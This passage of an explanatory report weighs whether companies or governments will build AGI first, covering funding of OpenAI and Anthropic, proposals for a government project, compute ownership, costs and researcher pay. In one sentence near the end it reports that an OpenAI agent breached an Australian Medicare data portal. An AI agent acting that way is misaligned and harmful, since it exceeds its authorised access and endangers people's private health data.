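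Google probably wanted to protect its reputation for accuracy as well as its advertising. Chatbots often made things up, and people relied on Google for correct answers. When Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. OpenAI had much less to lose from errors like this.

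The delay is also better evidence that Google was slow to release AI than that it was slow to build it. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and its PaLM model of April 2022 beat GPT-3 on many tests. But Google did fall behind in building models too. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was better than anything Google had shown.

Google then used its wealth to catch up. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and that December it announced the first Gemini models. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back. Gemini 3 led many public rankings in November 2025, and within weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red". Google has since lost that lead, but it remains close behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

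A small company that fell as far behind as Google did would probably have run out of money, but Google had its search profits and made its own AI chips. Goetz's list of Google's assets helps to explain this advantage of rich companies. The advantage matters less if all that counts is building AGI first, because catching up after another company has built it would be too late. Google took about three years to regain the lead.

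### New companies with old companies' money

OpenAI could overtake Google largely because Microsoft paid for its computers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by late 2025, according to Verdict. In October 2025 OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent at roughly $135 billion. This arrangement lets a new company pursue AGI without an older business to protect, while a large company pays for what the new one can't afford.

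The sums have since become much larger. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The round closed at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Much of this money was only promised. Amazon paid $15 billion at first and would pay the other $35 billion only under certain conditions, such as OpenAI listing its shares. SoftBank would pay in three instalments, according to The Information.

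In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It needs the money because by July it had already committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres.

Anthropic turned to Amazon and Google for funding. Amazon lent it billions of dollars in 2023 and 2024 through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives exchange prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Google, which already owned about 14 percent of the company, committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*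 (2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

By the time of Anthropic's IPO, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $33 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon now owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon could raise its share to 23.6 percent by converting all its remaining notes into shares, but its agreement with Anthropic currently prevents this.

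Much of the money Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic comes back to them. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing power. These commitments total about four and a half times what the two companies have invested. Some of their investment therefore finances purchases of their own services, but it still gives Anthropic computing power that it could hardly have paid for alone.

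By funding, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly count as large, well-funded organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and more than $130 billion into Anthropic. Before going public, Facebook had raised $2.4 billion and Uber roughly $20 billion. If OpenAI or Anthropic trains the first AGI, Goetz will have been right to expect a large investment, even though Google didn't build it.

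If Anthropic built strong AI first, it would be harder to count that as a win for Google or Amazon, because neither has a vote in the company. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has also weakened. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive, according to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access*.

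The investors also have influence that does not depend on voting. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's. Lichtenberg found that sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A supplier could seriously harm Anthropic by withholding computers or no longer selling its models. Anthropic limits this danger by buying from several suppliers.

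Financing a rival also lets a rich company profit if that rival builds AGI first. Suppose that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a 30 percent chance of doing so. Google would then have a 60 percent chance of owning at least part of the company that succeeds, because it has a stake in Anthropic. Amazon has even more reason to invest in rivals, since its own models trail the leaders', and it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

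## The case for a government project

Google and Amazon had to buy their shares of Anthropic, but a state can also take a company by law or by force. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. A takeoff, in his sense, is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in every field. Whoever made that transition first might gain enough of a lead to dominate everyone else.

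Bostrom distinguished the size of the team that builds the system from the size of the group that controls it, so a state could end up controlling strong AI even if Yudkowsky was right that a small team would build it.

### Watching the leaders

In 2014 intelligence agencies didn't seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. Bostrom presumed this was because almost everyone thought superintelligence was a long way off. If respected scientists came to believe it had a substantial chance of arriving soon, he expected the major agencies to start monitoring the people involved. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. To track the leading project, an agency might need to watch only the few with the most resources. Stopping everyone from doing AI research would be much harder, since he assumed it required only a personal computer.

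Frontier models now need enormous data centres, so the leading developers are easier to watch than Bostrom expected. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025) asked specialists in intelligence, energy and AI hardware whether the United States could hide the power use of a national superintelligence project from its adversaries. All of them thought it couldn't. If they are right, a company could hardly hide such a project from its own government.

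Bostrom also explained why officials might not react in time. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, the subject might become taboo or acquire a reputation for hype, and companies might lobby against anyone who threatened a profitable business. Political leaders might also ignore a correct warning. It took an extraordinary effort by a few physicists to get the Manhattan Project started, and President Roosevelt still doubted that it would work after it had reached full size. Bostrom therefore predicted only what states would do if they became alarmed in time, and he wasn't sure that they would.

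In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan called Bostrom's passage politically naive because it assumed that technology firms weren't already involved in national security. If Carrigan is right, a government would notice a breakthrough sooner than Bostrom feared, but it would have less need to nationalise the company responsible, since the two would already be working together.

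The AI researcher Paul Christiano came closer to Bostrom's view. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, he considered a company that AI had made economically dominant. He thought others were much more likely to confiscate the company's assets by force than the company was to steal the world's resources and get away with it, but he didn't say how likely either outcome was.

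### The runway

Bostrom mainly described how a state might take over someone else's project. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked when it would make sense for a state to launch its own.

Levin and Maas's answer depends on a problem's "surface area", their term for how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once. If the US government had spent 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the task into smaller problems, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and extra money could speed up each of them. Levin and Maas say that such a field has reached a "runway", meaning that the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years.

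They estimated the cost of such a sprint by comparing earlier projects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peak. The table gives their figures in roughly 2020 dollars.

| Project | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, as a share of the 2020 US economy | $80 billion |
| F-35 fighter, over 60 years | $16 billion |
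| International Space Station | $11–15 billion |
| ITER fusion reactor | just under $2 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | $475 million |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million |
| LIGO gravitational-wave detector | under $33 million |

The two most expensive efforts were those a government thought it urgently needed in order to beat a rival. Levin and Maas expected states to see AGI the same way once it looked achievable.

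Levin and Maas also expected the change to come suddenly. While no amount of money can buy AGI, a state loses little by cooperating with others. Once a state thinks it could sprint to AGI, it has to assume that its rivals could too. Levin and Maas compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither competed. In a made-up example, two states each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both sprint. If only one sprints, it gets 5 points and its rival gets 0. Sprinting therefore gains a state 2 points if its rival holds back and 1 point if its rival sprints. Fear of losing could start a sprint before anyone is sure that sprinting can reach AGI.

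States can start such a project too early. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI decades too soon. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought it most likely that a runway would appear but that the field hadn't reached it yet. They also allowed that there might never be a runway, because one last discovery could suddenly make AGI possible on existing machines.

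They proposed six signs that it was near. Researchers would have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would together produce AGI, and they would know how performance rises with computing power, data and training time. Progress would depend more on buying hardware than on hiring brilliant people. There would be several ways around each obstacle, and experiments would give quick results. Finally, well-informed organisations would start to behave differently. For example, a laboratory might raise far more money than before, or a government might put unexplained sums into partnerships with companies.

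Several of these signs have since appeared. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that nobody believed in a runway. OpenAI has now raised $122 billion in a single round. Researchers also have scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text. These are only part of what Levin and Maas wanted, because a model that predicts text better isn't always correspondingly better at work. There is also no agreed list of problems whose solutions would together produce AGI.

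Levin and Maas's argument is weakest on who would carry out a sprint. They defined a sprint as 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects and thought this was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Today 0.4 percent of US GDP is roughly $120 billion. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). Much of that will serve ordinary customers, but companies now spend on the scale that Levin and Maas expected only of the richest states. To outspend the four largest American technology investors ten to one, the federal government would need more than $7 trillion a year, about as much as it now spends on everything.

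This also changes the prisoner's dilemma. A government that holds back doesn't fall behind if companies on its own territory are already racing to build strong AI. It needs its own project only if it thinks that the companies will lose, or that it can't trust them with what they build.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought both were likely. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. In June 2024 he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, *The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought such a project was the only sane choice. His argument runs roughly as follows.

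1. AI will keep improving quickly enough to produce AGI within a few years and superintelligence by about 2030.
2. Superintelligence will decide wars, so a lead of a few months could matter more than any existing weapon.
3. Officials will come to believe this as the evidence accumulates, especially after a frightening demonstration or the discovery that China has infiltrated the AI companies.
4. Private companies can't protect, control or safely develop such a system on their own.
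5. The US government will therefore take charge of its development in one form or another.

Aschenbrenner based his claim about officials on his memory of early 2020. In late February hardly anyone in power took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. The comparison shows that Washington can change course very fast. But it gives less support to his case for a government project, because the government got its vaccines by paying private companies to develop them and ordering doses in advance, without taking over the companies.

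His main argument against leaving the work to companies was security. He thought that once Chinese intelligence made stealing a model's weights its top priority, no private firm could protect them without extensive help from American intelligence agencies. Researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and might have to work in secure government rooms. He thought security alone required a government project. He also objected to letting a chief executive command something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal, and he feared that competing companies would never agree to slow down when a model looked unsafe.

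Aschenbrenner didn't insist on literal nationalisation, and suggested that AI companies might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, which the laboratories would join more or less "voluntarily". A few hundred leading researchers would then move to a secure site.

This flexibility makes the forecast more likely to come true but harder to score, because anyone scoring it must distinguish a joint venture under the Pentagon's direction, which would count as a government project, from ordinary sales to the Pentagon, which would not. Aschenbrenner noted that even his main version would leave far more in private hands than the United States has ever allowed with nuclear weapons, since companies make parts for the weapons but may never possess a finished one.

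He also expected the government to be late. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and he had to wait months for it. In 1941 the American committee in charge received a British finding that a bomb was inevitable and ignored it for months. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness delayed the bomb by at least a year.

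No company was building an atomic bomb in the 1940s while officials hesitated, but several companies are building AGI now, so a similar delay could let one of them finish first. Aschenbrenner accepted that the government might understand what was happening only after AI systems had begun to improve themselves rapidly. In that case a company would already have built AGI, and the government would take charge of what came next.

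### A Manhattan Project on paper

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

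The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign large, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give a "DX rating" to the equipment these companies needed, which would put orders for it ahead of those from other customers.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the idea, said companies would do the work. "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," he said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), adding that the Manhattan Project had also consisted of contracts with industry. The chemical company DuPont did build and run the plant that made plutonium for the bomb, but the government owned the plant and decided what it would make. The Commission didn't ask for that kind of ownership, so its programme could end with a private company building AGI at public expense.

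Harris and Harris, who run a private firm called Gladstone AI, tried to work out what a real project would involve. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, special forces veterans and staff at the leading AI companies. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. They feared that a breakthrough in California might strengthen the Chinese military before the American one, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

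National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence and China steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's remaining work and gives the stolen technology to Chinese firms to finish. A state could then come first after private rivals had done nearly all of the research. These claims are hard to check because they come largely from unnamed people and Harris and Harris have blacked out many of the details. It is also easier to believe that China could steal a model than that it could overtake the company that built it, which would still have its own copy unless the sabotage worked.

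Their findings on how to run a project are much less favourable to governments. If one department had to oversee it, they favoured the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, didn't think the government would be good at running such a project day to day. AI moves too fast, and the government can't commit staff and money quickly enough. They recommended that officials supervise the project and look after its security, while the AI companies do the technical work.

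Harris and Harris also wanted private investors to keep paying for most of the project. At the time, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris suggested letting the project sell any model it could release safely and pass the profits to its investors. They thought Congress would pay the full cost only after AI had done damage resembling that of a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it would probably be too late to build a secure project.

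### Why a Manhattan Project is not inevitable

An early reply to Aschenbrenner accepted that AI would advance quickly and become essential to armies, but denied that governments would therefore take over its development. Electricity is also essential to armies, since every tank and missile factory runs on it, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project to develop it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computers. Private firms supply all of them, and the armed forces are often not the largest customer.

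On this view, governments usually need to keep only the last few steps of a supply chain secret. An enemy that understands electricity and jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production. Whether AGI resembles them depends on how much work remains after a company has trained the model. If an army has to add its own data, tools and plans before the model is useful in war, it can guard those additions and buy the model like any other supply.

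The dispute is about which part is hardest to copy. One reader answered that software for turning a model into a useful agent was cheap, and that a few engineers at a startup could write it in months. The difficult part was making the chips and assembling a vast cluster of them. The reader therefore thought the weights would need the same protection as enriched uranium, which returns to Aschenbrenner's case for a government project.

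But a government can control chips without owning the companies that use them. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to require tracking technology in export-controlled advanced chips. It also wanted Chinese users to rent the most powerful permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them, so that the chips' owners could cut off their access. The Commission classified a separate recommendation on technology competition with China.

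Chip controls don't prevent the theft of a finished model, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry. The companies would need much better security to prevent it, but that may not require a government project. Lockheed Martin, a private company, guards stealth aircraft designs under Pentagon rules.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, raised related objections to the Commission's project in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. He found no justification for it in the Commission's nearly 800 pages and suspected that someone had inserted it to test public reaction. He pointed out that a DX rating would put the government first in line for chips and transformers but wouldn't allow it to seize a company's assets. He also doubted that the United States would win a race between governments, because China could perhaps build a one-gigawatt data centre in six months and fill it with chips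 previously spread among many firms.

Ball asked who would choose between the merged companies' technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could stay. These are serious problems, because a project that chose the wrong approach or lost its best researchers might be slower than the companies it replaced. The Manhattan Project reduced the first risk by trying several ways of making bomb material at once. Ball also wondered whether AGI would need $100 billion data centres. That doubt looks weaker now, but the companies are willing to pay for such data centres, which gives more force to his question about what the government would add.

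Buying from companies is also simpler than replacing them. Several firms have models of similar quality, so a government can use one without waiting to build its own, and can change supplier if another gets ahead. Buying stops working if the sellers impose conditions that the government won't accept. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). If every leading company made similar demands, a government would have a much stronger reason to build its own model or seize one.

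### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about AI than about the government. He expected models to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI's models have since solved long-standing problems in mathematics. He also imagined frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking into critical systems by itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026), although the direct effects were minor.

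The US government has also become more involved, much as Bostrom expected. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. These measures give the government some power over who may use a model, but they don't put it in charge of building one.

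Most public proposals stop short of a government takeover. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the release of Anthropic's Mythos model as proof that the country needs a new kind of partnership between government and business. Improve the News Foundation's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission AI-Powered Scientific Initiative* reports that supporters of the Trump administration's Genesis Mission call it "Manhattan Project-level". The programme brings together national laboratories, universities and technology companies to speed up scientific research rather than to build AGI.

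The central part of the forecast hasn't happened. The leading companies still compete with one another, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Congress hasn't approved trillions of dollars for chips and power, and there is no public sign that the best researchers have moved to a secret site. Aschenbrenner gave the government until 2028, so he could still be right. But if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold by the end of 2028, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. A government project that started then would probably have to take over a system that a company had finished or nearly finished.

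## How far money, chips and researchers decide the outcome

Anyone who wants to build AGI needs chips, researchers and money, including a government that builds its own instead of taking over a company's. The richest organisations have the advantage if extra computing power reliably produces better models, but a small team still has a chance if a good idea can substitute for that computing power.

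### What computing power buys

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, checking its guess and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words and word fragments in the training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the prediction error *L* roughly followed a formula:

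*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*D*⁰·²⁸

*E* is the error that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable, and *A* and *B* are constants. If a developer divides its compute well between a bigger model and more text, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable error, and a hundred times as much removes about half.

These returns diminish quickly, but they are unusually predictable. A company can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it, which makes it easier to justify spending a billion dollars.

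Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined test scores with data on training compute and release dates, and estimated that algorithms at the frontier improve about ninefold a year, so that a developer needs only a ninth as much compute to get the same result a year later. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40 times.

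The compute used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so a fair comparison uses a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 9-fold, algorithms account for about 59 percent of the combined growth. Using the low and high ends of the range for algorithms gives 42 and 71 percent.

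*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much time people saved when newer models helped them with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributed 56 percent of the saving to compute and 44 percent to algorithms. That split is weak evidence, because if compute had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about 31 percent of the time.

Better algorithms therefore seem to matter about as much as compute, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the gains depend on having a lot of compute. Two changes could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they began training smaller models on more text, as the DeepMind formula recommends. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a team with few chips would gain little from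 either and might not notice that they worked. This result is an extrapolation from smaller experiments, so it may not hold exactly at the largest scales.

Finding a better algorithm also takes compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Less than 10 percent of it went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took about 12 percent (Z.ai) and 23 percent (MiniMax).

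Ideas can spread between companies, as Hanson expected, but two companies can't use the same chip at the same time. Once a new method is public, the organisation with the most compute can usually do the most with it. A small team gains a lead from its ideas only while it keeps them secret, and only if it has enough chips to use them.

### Who has the chips

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public records to find out who owns the machines that can train large models. Their dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

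Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent by early 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The remainder in 2025 had mixed ownership or a large government subsidy. The study doesn't separate governments from universities, so the share owned by governments alone must be lower than the combined figure.

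The US Department of Energy's Summit was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Its hardware, including 200,000 chips, was worth about $7 billion. The largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. The performance of leading company machines was growing by 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for public-sector ones.

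The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the companies' real share may be higher than the dataset shows. A large secret government machine would instead make the government share higher. Governments can also rent computers from cloud companies, so a government that owns few machines can still use many.

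*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold and who bought them. It estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts the share of all Chinese companies combined at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rented abroad.

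Pilz and colleagues gave China a larger share, about 15 percent, but they counted machines by location and had a much smaller sample. A more recent comparison also suggests a wide gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of large owners because they rent almost all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The unit is one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and the ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

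| Developer | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Compute doesn't determine the ranking of these five. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI, yet its best models are now level with OpenAI's. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic but has no model among the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceX agreed in 2026 to rent all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's main owner is one of the richest men in the world, but the company had more chips than it could profitably use itself, and its models were worse than Anthropic's.

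Still, even the smallest developer in the table had the equivalent of more than half a million H100s. Training a leading model seems to require a lot of compute, though compute alone isn't enough.

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent what it needed, but it would have to outbid the five developers. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A latecomer, even a government, can't get round this quickly by building its own factories.

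### The bill

The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using Epoch's data up to July 2026, Poleg found in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include only the energy for each run and the fraction of the hardware's working life it uses, so a developer that has to buy the hardware needs much more money upfront. In an older study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

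Universities have already largely dropped out of building frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. Epoch AI chooses which models count as notable, partly by whether they advance the state of the art, so the count favours organisations that can afford to train large models. It is therefore a reasonable guide to who can train a frontier model, though a poor one to who has the best ideas.

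A single training run is a small part of what a leading developer spends. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

The Manhattan Project cost an average of about 0.3 percent of US GDP a year between 1943 and 1945, slightly below the peak that Levin and Maas used. In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, the same share would be about $93 billion a year. Besides Amazon's $220 billion, Fortune's October figures for capital spending in 2026 are up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

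| Spending | Per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending planned for 2026 | $740 billion | 2.4% |
| Manhattan Project, scaled to today's economy | $93 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, compute at 2026 rates | $90 billion | 0.3% |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |

The four companies plan to spend about eight times as much as a modern Manhattan Project and 55 times as much as the Pentagon requested. Not all of that is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted that the largest data-centre companies spend some of their money on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. But even if only an eighth of the money went to AI, it would roughly equal the cost of a modern Manhattan Project.

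OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer comparison, because they are trying to build AGI. Their combined spending on compute is about the size of a Manhattan Project, although a large part of it pays for serving customers. The US government could afford that much, since $93 billion is about a tenth of its defence budget, but the money would buy roughly the compute that these two private companies already have.

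Governments would look like stronger contenders if AGI needed far more compute than companies can pay for. Epoch expected the capital spending of the five largest data-centre companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. It also warned that the leading developers may use up the world's spare compute within a few years. After that, expanding the developers' compute at the recent pace would require more than doubling world spending on AI data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thought this possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

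AI companies have so far found the money they need. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that a shortage of money was unlikely to be the next obstacle. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to train better models. A government project would not have this income unless it also sold its models.

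### Where the researchers work

Researchers have also moved to the companies. In 2011, industry and academia each hired about 41 percent of new AI PhDs from universities in the United States and Canada, according to the 2024 AI Index. By 2022, industry hired 71 percent and academia 20 percent. Governments have hired only about 1 percent. These figures are old and cover only new graduates, but there has been no sign since that governments have become more attractive to them.

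Pay is an obvious reason. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half that amount. That offer was exceptional, but ordinary staff at the leading companies are also very well paid. OpenAI's employees reportedly received an average of about $1.5 million each in shares in 2025. In China, a researcher who helped build DeepSeek's R1 model joined ByteDance for about $14 million a year, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*.

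Most US federal employees can't earn more than about $197,000 a year in salary. Agencies can pay up to about $250,000 for a few critical posts, and more with the president's approval. Deitke's reported package works out at more than 300 times the ordinary limit.

The US government could avoid the federal pay limit by having a contractor run its AI project. Contractors already run most of the national laboratories, including Los Alamos, and their staff aren't on the federal pay scale. The government would still have to persuade Congress to pay some researchers more than a hundred times as much as the president, or hope that patriotism and access to secret work would make up for lower pay.

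High pay doesn't prove that a project needs a lot of researchers. If the company with the newest model wins most of the customers, a researcher who brings the release forward by a few weeks can be worth millions, even if hiring a hundred more people would hardly help. Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances fit this explanation. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI's about $6.5 million, more than at any of the large public technology companies Epoch compared them with. Both have fairly few staff for their size and enormous numbers of chips.

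Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about people, since a few exceptional researchers do seem to matter more than a large workforce. But in Epoch's older study of training costs, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model and hardware for 47 to 67 percent, so a project that spent less on staff would still have to pay most of the total.

### DeepSeek as a test case

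DeepSeek is the best evidence that a small organisation can compete. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). In January 2025, when it reportedly had about 200 employees, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. OpenAI had first shown o1 four months earlier.

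The cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, shocked investors. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek used about a tenth as much chip time, though some observers doubt its numbers.

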